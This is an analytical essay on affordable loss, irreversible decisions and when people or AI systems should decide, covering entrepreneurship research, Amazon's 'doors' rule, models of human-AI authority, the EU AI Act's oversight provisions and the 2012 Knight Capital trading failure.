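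The limit also has to reflect what the person who would bear the loss can afford. Half of the $4 million behind FedEx belonged to Smith's sister, and his tolerance for risk did not determine whether she could afford to lose it. Dew and colleagues expect each person who puts resources into a venture to assess their own affordable loss. If the founder of venture A finds investors for the other $170,000, each of them needs a limit too. A founder who mortgages the family home also risks something that others depend on, whether or not they have agreed.

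A bank's software could estimate from a founder's accounts how much she could lose without missing a mortgage payment. But neither the accounts nor the business plan would show how much she was willing to give up for the chance to run her own company, so she has to supply that part of the limit. This is a more specific reason to leave the decision to her than the fact that the money cannot be recovered. Once she has set the limit, a program could enforce it, perhaps more reliably than she would after two difficult years.

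### What critics say, and the replies

If venture A has a 90% chance of success, keeping to the $30,000 limit means giving up an expected gain of $700,000 for one of $10,000. This looks like a serious mistake, and critics could fairly say the founder has ignored the upside. Sarasvathy replies that the prospect of gain still motivates founders, but they do not need to predict it accurately. She also notes that a founder who calculates expected returns can use affordable loss to cap her investment. Such a founder would compare returns only among the ventures she could survive losing.

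That reply is strongest when the founder has little idea of p. If she has good evidence that p is 0.9, she should look hard for investors before giving up on A. Dew and colleagues accept that founders who limit their losses may invest too little and miss large successes, especially in fast-growing markets where companies need a lot of money quickly. They suggest that these companies may need investors who do make predictions, such as venture capitalists.

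In one survey of angel investors, wealthy people who put their own money into new companies, those who emphasised non-predictive strategies had fewer failures and, contrary to expectation, no fewer big successes. Affordable loss was only one of those strategies, so the survey does not isolate its effect.

The test may also lead people to make too many bad bets. Venture B would pass the $30,000 test even with a one-in-ten chance of success, at which it would lose $10,000 on average. Dew and colleagues acknowledge that founders using the principle may start companies with negative expected value. They predict that founders will start more companies and lose less when one fails, but they leave open which effect matters more for the economy.

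Part of the answer is to apply the limit to the founder's total losses, since small losses can add up. With $30,000, she can afford to fail at venture B once but not twice. In the version Dew and colleagues teach, a founder might commit only half of what she can afford to lose, so that she can try again. They also tell her to go ahead only if the venture would be worth trying even if she lost the whole investment. That rules out bets she would make purely for the money but allows a financially poor bet that she values for the independence or the experience. A program that buys office supplies gains neither independence nor experience, so this defence does not apply to its purchases.

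It is also hard to tell whether the principle improves results, because researchers have measured it inconsistently. Some treat affordable loss as a separate habit and others as one sign of a general effectual style. Most questionnaires measure willingness, for example by asking whether a firm is careful not to commit more than it could afford to lose, and hardly any measure ability. A 2009 review of 35 articles covering 9,897 ventures found only four studies with a usable measure, and no significant link with performance. Among later studies that Martina reviews, one linked affordable loss to worse venture performance and another linked it to better firm performance. The researchers who found the negative link suggested that companies need committed resources to do well, so minimising losses can hold them back.

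A founder can set her limit at $30,000 even though researchers haven't agreed on a questionnaire. But because their results conflict, nobody should recommend the principle as a way to make companies more successful. The better argument for it is that a founder who sets the limit correctly and keeps to it will, by arithmetic, still be solvent if the company fails.

Rapp and colleagues doubt that a founder can set the limit on her losses as easily as the theory suggests. In 2013, Sarasvathy and Nicholas Dew argued that entrepreneurship can proceed "without judgment". Rapp and colleagues ask readers to imagine a founder who decides that she can afford to lose $20,000 and spends it. Soon afterwards, a parent needs medical treatment, a hailstorm damages her house, or a better business idea comes along. She now needs the $20,000, so the loss is no longer affordable. She would have had to predict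 her future needs to set the limit well.

Some of this dispute is about how to define judgement. Sarasvathy and Dew were criticising a definition of it as the ability to make decisions that turn out well. Rapp and colleagues also reject that definition as circular, but their own definitions are so broad that almost any deliberate action involves judgement, including effectuation. The hailstorm example is more persuasive because it contradicts Sarasvathy's specific claim that a founder needs to know only her current finances and her commitment in the worst case.

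The example still leaves a more modest case for affordable loss. A founder who uses it doesn't have to forecast her company's gains, but she does have to forecast her own circumstances. She is probably better at that, since she knows more about her parents' health and the state of her roof than about demand for a product nobody has sold. She can also keep some money in reserve for surprises, protection that a better forecast of p would not give her.

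### What twelve Moroccan entrepreneurs gave to AI

AI tools can now make some of these forecasts for founders. For *Dancing with AI*, El Guili (2025) interviewed twelve Moroccan entrepreneurs about how they divided work between themselves and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All twelve used such tools regularly and were expanding abroad. Four worked in agriculture, four in traditional crafts and four in sports technology. The interviews took place between January and May 2025 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes each.

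The entrepreneurs generally used AI for analysis and made decisions that depended on trust themselves. The founder of a sports technology company in Casablanca used ChatGPT to study market reports and competitors' prices, and estimated his reliance on AI for this work at about 70%. For negotiations with the directors of sports academies, he estimated it at about 30% and used AI only to prepare. "I use AI for the math, never for the trust," he said. An olive oil exporter had AI write reports on European rules and prices, asked mentors what the reports meant for his business relationships, and then decided for himself.

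Some had changed which tasks they gave to AI after a bad experience. European buyers rejected AI-written descriptions from a textile business in Fès as inauthentic, so the owner kept AI for technical details such as thread counts and wrote the stories behind the cloth personally. A potter whose buyers disliked his AI-drafted emails cut his use to almost nothing. During supply disruptions in early 2024, a distributor of farm equipment stopped relying on AI analysis and called people he knew instead, because the AI could process global shipping data but missed the informal local arrangements that got goods moving.

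El Guili argues that AI helps founders apply affordable loss because it lets them test ideas cheaply. This is plausible, since a market report that costs almost nothing leaves a founder more money for the venture. But none of the five entrepreneurs the paper describes in detail names an amount he or she could afford to lose. El Guili treats the distributor's story as support for affordable loss, though it shows only that the distributor preferred a source with better local information.

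The interviews are also weak evidence of where entrepreneurs draw the line. El Guili asked the entrepreneurs to distinguish analytical decisions from ones that depended on trust, so his questions suggested the division that the study reports. The percentages are the entrepreneurs' own estimates. Even if twelve randomly chosen entrepreneurs had all drawn the same line, it would still be statistically plausible that about one in five such entrepreneurs would draw it elsewhere. El Guili instead chose regular users of AI who were willing to discuss it, all from one country.

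The interviews also don't show whether trust was the real reason people kept a decision for themselves. The sports founder feared he would lose an academy director if he let AI write to him. An email takes little effort to send, but a damaged relationship can be hard to repair, so the founder may have been keeping the decisions he could not reverse. To separate the two explanations, an interviewer would have to ask about decisions that need trust but are easy to undo, and about irreversible decisions that don't need trust.

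## Amazon's two kinds of decision, and why irreversibility might call for a person

Companies were deciding who should make irreversible decisions long before they had AI agents. In Amazon's letter to shareholders for 2015, when the company had more than 230,000 employees, its founder Jeff Bezos compared decisions to doors. A one-way door is a decision that is consequential and irreversible or nearly irreversible. A two-way door is a decision that the company can reverse, so nobody has to live with a poor choice for long.

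Bezos wanted people to make one-way decisions slowly, after careful thought and wide consultation. Individuals with good judgement, or small groups, could make two-way decisions quickly. He did not say in 2015 who should have the final word on one-way decisions, but Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying they "should be elevated up to the senior executives". Andy Jassy, his successor as chief executive, wrote in Amazon's letter for 2024 that the employees doing the work should feel they own the two-way decisions, which he said were the vast majority of decisions.

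Bezos was trying to prevent two errors. The first is that a growing company may start to use its slow process for every decision, which makes it timid and leads it to try too few experiments. The second is using the quick process for a one-way decision. He gave the second error only a footnote, because companies that make it habitually "go extinct before they get large". He acknowledged the survivorship bias, since the companies that became large are the ones that avoided this error.

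In the following year's letter, *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, he advised making most decisions with about 70% of the information one would like to have. Waiting for 90% is usually too slow, and a company that corrects its mistakes quickly loses less by being wrong. The factory example put numbers on this trade-off between the cost of delay and the cost of withdrawal.

A one-way door has to be consequential as well as irreversible, and people who borrow the metaphor can easily forget the first condition. The 2016 letter describes a decision that was probably irreversible but affordable. A team at Amazon Studios wanted to make a show that Bezos doubted would be interesting enough, and he told them to go ahead. A studio can't recover most of what it spends on a show that nobody watches, but Amazon could afford the loss. Whether or not a decision was reversible, Bezos also wanted teams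 to refer it to senior people when they disagreed too deeply to settle it themselves, as they did over letting other sellers compete on Amazon's own product pages.

### Whether the rule works

The main evidence for the rule is Amazon's own success. Its shareholders earned a return of nearly 64,000% over the company's first 20 years, according to MIT Sloan (2025), but many other things could explain that. Amazon also failed with a hotel-booking site, a payment service, a line of diapers and a phone that it discontinued a year after launch. These failures are consistent with the rule, since a company that can easily reverse its decisions should try many things and drop most of them. A better test would be to have employees classify decisions in advance, and then compare the results with those of similar companies that use one process for every decision.

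Jassy's letter gives one reason to doubt how well the rule works. In autumn 2024 he asked employees for examples of bureaucracy and received almost 1,000 emails, which led to over 375 changes. Amazon still had plenty of unnecessary process nine years after the letter about doors, though it might have had more without the rule.

The rule also divided decisions among people. Bezos described in 2016 how machine learning helped Amazon forecast demand, rank search results and detect fraud, but he did not use the doors to decide what those systems could do. Applying the rule to an AI agent, as SitePoint's article did, replaces the junior employee with a program and the senior executive with any available person. But the junior employee was also human, so being human can't have qualified the executive to decide. The executive presumably had wider knowledge, more authority, or more responsibility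 for the result.

### From "irreversible" to "a person decides"

Suppose a person makes the wrong booking 4% of the time and an AI agent 1% of the time. Call these error rates h and m. Giving the decision to the person raises the expected loss by

(h − m) × S(1 − r).

On a $10,000 booking, the person's errors cost an extra $30 on average if the booking is 90% refundable, and an extra $300 if it is non-refundable. Irreversibility makes it more important to choose the better decision-maker, but it doesn't make the person better. If the agent is more accurate, irreversibility on its own is a reason to let the agent decide.

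Li (2026) argues in *Metis AI* that AI systems are particularly prone to committing too early, because a system that maximises expected value treats each decision as a single calculation and ignores the value of waiting. That is a fair criticism of a badly specified system, but a program can be written to include the value of waiting in its calculation, and people can also overlook it.

Instead of relying on a person's judgement, a company that distrusts the agent can also adopt a fixed rule, such as never booking non-refundable rooms. *Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2022) defines a rule as taking the same action whatever the circumstances, while better predictions let a company adapt its choice to each case. In the paper's model, rules remain attractive when the stakes are high and one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. For example,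 building codes require every new house to resist fire, so nobody has to decide this for each house.

Agrawal and colleagues also discuss measures that limit the damage after something goes wrong. Notre Dame cathedral in Paris did not have sprinklers throughout its roof, so the plan to protect this irreplaceable building from fire relied on a person responding quickly. In the 2019 fire, 30 minutes passed between the alert and the discovery of the flames, because the guard lacked training and experience and the alert system was confusing.

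There are several other possible reasons for a person to make an irreversible decision, and each works only under certain conditions.

### Answering for the loss and bearing it

A person can be held responsible for a loss, and perhaps made to pay for it, but a program can't. Li calls it "accountability anchoring" when law or professional practice requires a named person to take responsibility for a task, even if software could easily do the work. Li treats this as separate from irreversibility. For example, an algorithm that executes a $500 million trade makes an irreversible commitment, but the trade may not require a particular person to answer for it.

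One person often answers for a loss that others bear. A founder who spends her savings bears the loss herself, and only she can judge how much she is willing to lose. That is a reason for her to keep the decision. It doesn't apply to an executive who approves a phone that fails, because the executive answers to the board for the loss but the shareholders bear most of it.

If the AI is more accurate, whoever bears the loss may want it to decide. At the error rates above, a sole trader who insists on choosing her own non-refundable rooms would pay an extra $300 on average. She may think that is worth it, or she could delegate the booking and set a loss limit. Her stake in the outcome gives her a right to choose who decides, but doesn't oblige her to decide herself. A company can likewise hold a manager answerable for selecting, testing and limiting the system without asking the manager to make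 each booking.

The argument is weakest when the answerable person can't influence the result. A manager with 300 approvals to make in a day may take the blame for an error she had no real chance of noticing. Even people with full authority can miss an error, as happened when Citibank mistakenly paid Revlon's lenders in 2020. Blaming someone afterwards may help victims get compensation, but it doesn't restore what they lost.

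### Learning when a mistake is final or a case is rare

If a mistake bankrupts the company, a program that learns by trial and error can't use the lesson in later decisions, but neither can a person. People have an advantage only if they can foresee a failure they have never experienced, perhaps because they have studied other companies. They won't always have that advantage, because developers can also train a program on other companies' records or on simulated failures.

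A company can survive most irreversible mistakes and learn from them. An agent that books non-refundable rooms for the wrong week will book rooms again next month, and its developers can use the error to improve it. Only a loss that the company can't survive stops the learning, so this argument for having a person decide depends on the affordable loss test.

Large, irreversible commitments also tend to be rare, so a system may have few examples to learn from, and its owner will find it hard to measure its accuracy. If it has handled 20 similar cases without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that figure to 1% would take about 300 cases without a mistake. The same arithmetic applies to an executive who has made 20 successful acquisitions. A shortage of cases is therefore not evidence in favour of either the person or the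 system, though it may leave a company unable to tell which is more accurate.

The case for letting a person decide is stronger if they have relevant information that the system lacks. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) gives the examples of a truck driver who can cope with an unusual street layout around roadworks and a hiring manager who notices qualities that don't appear on a CV. A person can have this advantage in reversible decisions too.

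Some irreversible commitments are common. Trading firms make huge numbers of trades they can't reverse, so a trading system may have plenty of data. If a firm has tested the system on a large record of similar cases and found it more accurate than its staff, a shortage of training data is no longer a reason to have the staff decide.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

A company might use a second AI agent to check the first. If both run on the same model, the checker may miss exactly the errors that the first agent tends to make. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies a formula from research on software reliability to this problem. For a task x, let b(x) be the chance that the first system makes an error, and t(x) the chance that the checker misses it. If the two chances are independent for any given task, the share of all tasks in which an error gets through is

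E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t).

E is the average over all tasks. The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when both systems tend to do badly on the same tasks.

Suppose the agent books the wrong week in 2% of cases, and the checker misses half of the errors that testers plant. If the checker also missed half of the agent's own errors, 1% of bookings would still be wrong after the check. But if the two systems misread dates in the same way, the checker might miss 90% of the agent's errors, and 1.8% of bookings would be wrong. Ghanem measures how far the systems fail together by dividing the miss rate for the agent's own errors by the miss rate for planted errors. Here the ratio is 90% divided by 50%, or 1.8, and a ratio of 1 would mean that they fail independently.

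A person can help even if they are a worse checker on average. Someone who misses 80% of all errors, but is no more likely to miss the agent's errors than any others, would let 1.6% of all bookings through with the wrong week, slightly fewer than the copy would. This supports using the person as a check but not giving them the decision, because they might also overrule correct bookings.

People are not always independent either. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs that people had written separately failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A person who sees the machine's answer before forming a view is also no longer independent of it. Bezos describes his worry about the same effect among colleagues in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jeff Bezos*, where he explains that he speaks last in meetings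 because even strong-willed people doubt themselves after hearing his opinion.

A simple program that compares the booking with the dates in the staff calendar may be an easier way to get an independent check, because it does not share the agent's way of misreading an email. Ghanem accepts that such tools can replace a person for the errors they cover, and leaves people with three narrower roles: deciding what the system is supposed to do, answering for it, and stopping it as a last resort. Researchers have measured shared errors between pairs of AI systems, but his larger claim, that systems with a common origin fail together when they build, defend and test software, is still a hypothesis.

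### A claim to human judgement

People affected by a decision may be entitled to have another person consider their case. Li describes an oncologist planning treatment for a 72-year-old with lung cancer whose family disagrees about how aggressive the treatment should be. The oncologist has to find out what quality of life means to this patient, who may only work that out while they talk. Li argues that a diagnosis signed by a physician is a different social act from the same diagnosis produced by an algorithm, because the physician takes responsibility for it.

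This claim does not depend on accuracy, so it can hold even if the system performs better. But the patient may get a worse result because of it. If the claim is hers, she should be able to waive it and follow the more accurate recommendation. The claim also doesn't justify every kind of human judgement. Athey and colleagues mention a hiring manager who wants to discriminate by race or gender, and an applicant has no reason to welcome that manager's involvement.

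Irreversibility affects when a person has to be involved. If a bank's software wrongly refuses someone a loan, a member of staff can hear an appeal and approve it, so only people who object need a human decision. If the outcome cannot be reversed, an appeal comes too late, so any human judgement has to come beforehand. But for the company's own hotel rooms, nobody outside the company has a claim to human judgement, even if the booking is non-refundable.

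### How authority affects a person's effort

Authority can also change how hard a person works. In Athey and colleagues' model, an employer decides whether an employee or an AI should have the final say over which project to pursue. With probability E, the AI learns what every project is worth and recommends the best one for the employer, worth B. With probability e, which rises with effort, the employee learns the same and recommends a personal favourite, worth αB to the employer. α is between 0 and 1 and measures how well the employee's choice serves the employer.

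If whoever has authority learns nothing, they follow the other's recommendation. If neither learns anything, they choose a safe project worth nothing. The employer can therefore expect

- eαB + (1 − e)EB if the employee decides, and
- EB + (1 − E)eαB if the AI decides.

For any given level of employee effort, e, the AI should decide, because its choice is better for the employer. But the employee has less reason to make an effort when the AI decides, because their work then matters only if the AI has found nothing. Athey and colleagues call this falling "asleep at the wheel".

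The table uses invented numbers. The employer gets 100 from its best project and 90 from the employee's favourite. The employee gets half as much benefit from the employer's best project as from the favourite. With a simple cost of effort, e²/2, the employee's chance of success is 1 − E/2 with authority and 1 − E without it.

| AI's chance of success | Employee's chance if the employee decides | Employee's chance if the AI decides | Employer's payoff if the employee decides | Employer's payoff if the AI decides |
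|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no AI) | 100% | 100% | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 80.0 | 72.5 |
| 80% | 60% | 20% | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| 90% | 55% | 10% | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| 100% | 50% | 0% | 95.0 | 100.0 |

When the AI succeeds 80% of the time, it beats the employee both in how often it finds a good project and in how good that project is. The employer should still let the employee decide, because taking away authority would cut the employee's success rate from 60% to 20%. The AI should decide only once its own success rate passes 87.5%. (For this type of effort cost, the working paper gives a simpler condition, 1 ≥ αβ, where β is the half in this example. That condition would always favour the AI, but it appears to rest on an inverted ratio of the two effort levels. The table comes directly from the payoffs.)

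An AI that succeeds half the time makes this employer worse off than having no AI, since the employee relies on it too much. Athey and colleagues therefore find that an employer may prefer a worse AI, and they distinguish four types:

- A replacement AI is reliable enough to make the decision and eventually take over the job.
- An augmentation AI helps a person who keeps authority, and every improvement in it is worth having.
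- An "unreliable" AI makes the decision, but the employer keeps it weaker than necessary so that the employee stays alert.
- An "antagonistic" AI is one that the employer biases towards projects the employee dislikes, which gives the employee a reason to find something better.

This is the best argument here for human authority over a more accurate system, but it is theoretical. Applying it requires knowing how much a particular person's effort falls when an AI takes over. The argument also doesn't depend on irreversibility, which isn't part of the model. Jassy has a similar reason for wanting Amazon's employees to own their two-way decisions, which are the ones Amazon can reverse.

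The person's authority also has to go beyond signing off. In the model, the employee chooses how hard to investigate before seeing the AI's recommendation. A manager who is shown only a finished proposal to approve is in a different position, and may investigate no harder than if the AI had the final say.

### When the AI stops exploring

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* (2026), a paper in *Strategy Science*, describes another role for people. It models a market in which every company lets an AI agent choose its business model. Each agent has a very large but finite catalogue of business models and a set of theories for predicting how they will perform. It picks the business model with the highest predicted profit over a fixed number of periods, observes the result, updates its predictions and picks again. It never observes how much an untried business model would have earned.

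The paper proves that the agents eventually settle into a self-confirming equilibrium. Each agent predicts the results of its own choices almost perfectly and makes the best choice given what it believes. But its beliefs about untried options may be wrong, and they stay uncorrected because the agent has no reason to try those options. New business models become rare long before the agents have tried everything in the catalogue.

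In the paper's example, two companies each use an AI to choose how much to produce. The market price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. Each company can produce 22.5, 30 or 45 units. Each AI's initial profit estimates are 837 for the lowest output, 778 for the middle one and 534 for the highest, so both choose the lowest. Leaving aside random noise in the observed price, each company then earns about 1,013. A company that switched to 30 units while its rival stayed at 22.5 would earn 1,125, but neither AI ever learns this.

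A manager could break the pattern by adding a business model that was not in the catalogue, which would make the AI start exploring again. But the paper finds that managers have little reason to do so when profits are already high. In its example, if both companies moved to 30 units, each would earn only 900. The gain would go to customers, who would pay 40 instead of 55, rather than to the companies the managers work for.

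The trap also does not require an irreversible decision. Each company could change its output in the next period, so Bezos's rule would treat each choice as a two-way door and allow someone to make it quickly. A company that involved people only in irreversible decisions would never notice the problem. It would do better to have someone occasionally ask which options the AI has not considered.

An irreversible decision might not require a person. The paper assumes that people can recognise when their list of options is incomplete and that current AI systems can't. It supports this assumption with a list of abilities in which AI falls short, but some of the evidence is old. For instance, it cites a 2023 study to show that AI systems do much worse than people on the ARC reasoning puzzles, and AI scores on the original version have risen sharply since then. The paper leaves open whether the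 human advantage will last. In the two-company example, a rule that made each AI occasionally try every option would correct its beliefs without anyone's help, though it would not add new options to the catalogue. People can fall into the same trap, as managers do when they underinvest in improvements whose benefits they have never seen.

### The EU AI Act

European law connects reversibility with human oversight only indirectly. The AI Act of 2024 lists high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants and assessing whether people are creditworthy. Under Article 7, the European Commission can add a use within the areas already listed if it poses at least as great a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the existing ones. One of the eleven factors the Commission must consider under Article 7(2) is the extent to which the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", taking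 into account the technical means of correcting or reversing it.

The same clause rules out treating an outcome as easily reversible if it harms health, safety or fundamental rights. Those are the harms the Commission is assessing, so a company can't easily argue that a harmful use is low-risk because someone can reverse the result. But losing $10,000 on hotel rooms is not in itself such a harm, so a booking agent would not become high-risk merely because its bookings were non-refundable.

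Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Oversight must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Article 14 applies to every high-risk use, whether or not the outcome is reversible, and does not generally require a person to make each decision.

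The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The high-risk requirements, including Article 14, do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for the listed uses on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed that date to 2 December 2027. The law also set a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

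## Knight Capital: loss limits set by people and enforced by machines

The EU's oversight rule relies on people being able to stop a system before it does much harm. At Knight Capital, a US trading firm, senior staff could see a faulty program's trades accumulating on the morning of 1 August 2012. The program still ran for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described these events in the order settling its case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

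### How 212 orders became 4 million trades

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main systems, a router called SMARS, split a customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. An order for 1,000 shares might become ten orders for 100 each.

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was due to open a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part. Knight meant this code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on.

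Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, nothing would stop Power Peg once an order set it off.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.

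Knight turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unrequested shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others, and would have to buy them back.

From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and a "Power Peg disabled" error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them, so nobody acted before the market opened at 9:30.

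Once trading began, senior staff noticed the positions building up, but they could not quickly tell where these came from because the account held positions from several sources. The technicians looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers started running Power Peg too. Installing the code had looked reversible, but uninstalling it made the problem worse.

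### A loss the firm could not afford

Knight first estimated the loss at $440 million. In its third-quarter results, it reported a total of $461.1 million before tax, including some related costs (Knight Capital Group, 2012). The table compares that total with the firm's resources a month before the failure. The market value comes from Knight's *Form 10-K*, and the other resource figures come from its *Form 10-Q* (2012).

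| Knight's resources on 30 June 2012 | Amount | Loss as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' equity | $1,497 million | 31% |
| Market value of shares held by outside investors | $839 million | 55% |
| Cash | $365 million | 126% |
| US brokerage units' capital above the legal minimum | $270 million | 171% |

Knight had enough equity to cover the loss, but a trading firm also needs customers to send it orders and other firms to trade with it and lend to it. In a notice about its rescue, Knight Capital Group (2012) acknowledged that the loss had destroyed the confidence of these customers and firms and caused a cash shortage that threatened its survival. A firm's affordable loss can therefore be well below what its balance sheet suggests.

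Five days after the failure, investors put $400 million into Knight in return for preferred shares convertible into about 73% of the company. An issue of that size would normally have needed shareholder approval, but Knight went ahead without it. Knight's common stock lost three-quarters of its value in two days, according to KSL's *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch*. Knight maintained that its brokerage units met their legal capital requirements throughout, but the SEC found "significant net capital problems".

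An earlier loss gives some idea of what Knight could afford. Knight had lost $35.4 million on Facebook's stock market debut that May and still made a net profit of $3.3 million for the quarter. The August loss was 13 times as large as the Facebook loss.

### Why most of the trades had to stand

Knight could not undo a trade unless the exchange cancelled it. US exchanges cancel "clearly erroneous" trades if the price was wrong, regardless of whether the trader meant to trade. Nasdaq's rule covers prices substantially out of line with the market at the time (Treasury & Risk, *Nasdaq Cancels Some Trades*, 2012). An exchange would therefore not cancel a program's purchase of a million unwanted shares at the going price.

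The exchanges had recently lost much of their discretion over cancellations. After the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered, they cancelled trades using a threshold of 60%. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010) found that traders could not follow how the exchanges had chosen this figure, which added to the confusion. The SEC approved clearer standards as a pilot that September, and the NYSE later extended its part of the pilot to February 2013 (SEC, 2012).

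The NYSE set the threshold for cancelling Knight's trades at 30% above or below the opening price, according to a news report, *Latest Market Glitch Shows 'Trading Out of Control'* (2012). The exchange identified irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. One of the six was Wizzard Software, whose shares had closed at $3.50 the day before and rose to $14.76. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading on New York Stock Exchange* reported that the exchange cancelled Wizzard trades at $4.68 or more. That cut-off implies an opening price of $3.60, so a purchase at $4.60 would have stood even though it was 28% above the opening price.

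Most of the 154 stocks moved much less. The SEC counted 37 in which the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half the trading. The damage came mainly from the number of shares Knight traded, which a test based on price does not measure.

Knight wanted to cancel more of its trades, but the SEC held to the rules, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators* (2012). In a statement summarised in CMS's *SEC* (2012), the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, defended the rules on the grounds that they gave the market certainty about which trades would stand. This is a good reason, because someone who sold shares to Knight might have spent the proceeds on other shares a minute later, and cancelling the sale would have passed some of Knight's loss to a person who had made no mistake. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, outsiders had already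 acted on the change.

Whether a firm can cancel mistaken trades also depends on the market. In August 2013, Goldman Sachs's software placed many mistaken trades on US options exchanges. Themis Trading (2013), a brokerage, pointed out that the exchanges were going to cancel those trades, although Knight had been forced to honor its own.

### What it cost to sell the positions

Knight could still get out of its positions by selling the shares it had bought and buying back those it had sold. This was expensive because its own orders had moved prices against it. Suppose a share normally trades at $10, and a runaway program pushes the price up as it buys, paying $10.40 on average. When the program stops, the price falls back to $10. If the firm then sells so many shares so quickly that it gets only $9.80 on average, it loses 40 cents a share from buying and another 20 cents from selling, or 60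 cents in total.

Knight waited until the market closed and then sold the positions to Goldman Sachs as a single block, according to unnamed CNBC sources quoted in *All Eyes on Knight Capital Group Inc* (2012). Some of the shares were hard to sell and Knight was in a hurry, which would have weakened its bargaining position. The same report claims that Goldman charged $440 million for the deal, but that was also Knight's first estimate of its total loss, so the report may have confused the two.

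The positions Knight bought and sold totaled about $6.65 billion, and the trading loss was 6.9% of that. If the full amount counts as the stake S, Knight recovered about 93% of it, a higher share than in the first example's refundable hotel booking. A largely recoverable commitment can still ruin whoever made it if the stake is large enough.

### The Market Access Rule

The SEC already had a rule that should have limited the damage. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, including those that let customers use their connection.

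The rule requires a broker to set limits in advance, with a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for the firm as a whole. The limits must be appropriate, but the rule does not specify amounts. Knight had limits on the positions of some trading groups, but those limits did not count orders still waiting to be filled. It had no firm-wide limit that could automatically stop orders.

The broker's systems must then check orders before they reach the market and block any that would break a limit, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Knight had checks like these at earlier stages, but too few at the point where child orders left the router. One check kept order prices within 9.5% of the best available price, but it did not apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened.

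Knight relied instead on a monitoring tool called PMON, which showed positions only after trades happened. PMON sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. It also lagged when trading was heavy, as it was that morning.

The broker also has to keep control of the checks, because otherwise a customer who wanted to trade more could loosen the limit. The rule has a narrow exception. According to SEC staff guidance summarised in the National Law Review's *Securities and Exchange Commission Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5*, a broker may hand specific regulatory checks to a client that is itself a broker, but only if the client is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account.

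Finally, the broker must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply, but it did not certify that the controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake he had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed a report with a similar error. Their signatures made them answerable for the controls, but the reviews they signed off on had never covered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

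Knight's most important failure was that it did not connect a limit to the router. People had set a sensible position limit of $2 million on the account that received the unwanted trades, but no machine enforced it. At that morning's average pace, Knight would have passed the limit in less than a second, and it finished with more than 3,000 times that amount. Knight knew how to build such a connection, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they broke their profit and loss limits.

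Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of the loss, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) said the case was its first under the rule.

### Why approving each order would not have helped

Knight's router made nearly 1,500 trades a second. At five seconds each, a person working full time would have needed almost three years to approve all 4 million trades.

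A person could have carefully reviewed the 212 parent orders and still had no reason to reject them, because customers had really placed them. The error arose later, when the router carried out the orders. Approving transactions one at a time has other weaknesses even at a slower pace, as Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders shows.

People were better placed to decide how much the firm could afford to lose, because they could do so before the market opened, with time to think. A program had to check the running total against that limit before sending each order, because no person could do it that fast. The same division of work suits AI agents whose small purchases add up.

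Knight also did not require a second person to approve the installation. The SEC concluded that a simple second check could have revealed the missed server and prevented the whole episode. Installations are rare, and a colleague can take as long as necessary to compare eight servers. Correcting the mistake before the market opened would have taken a few minutes.

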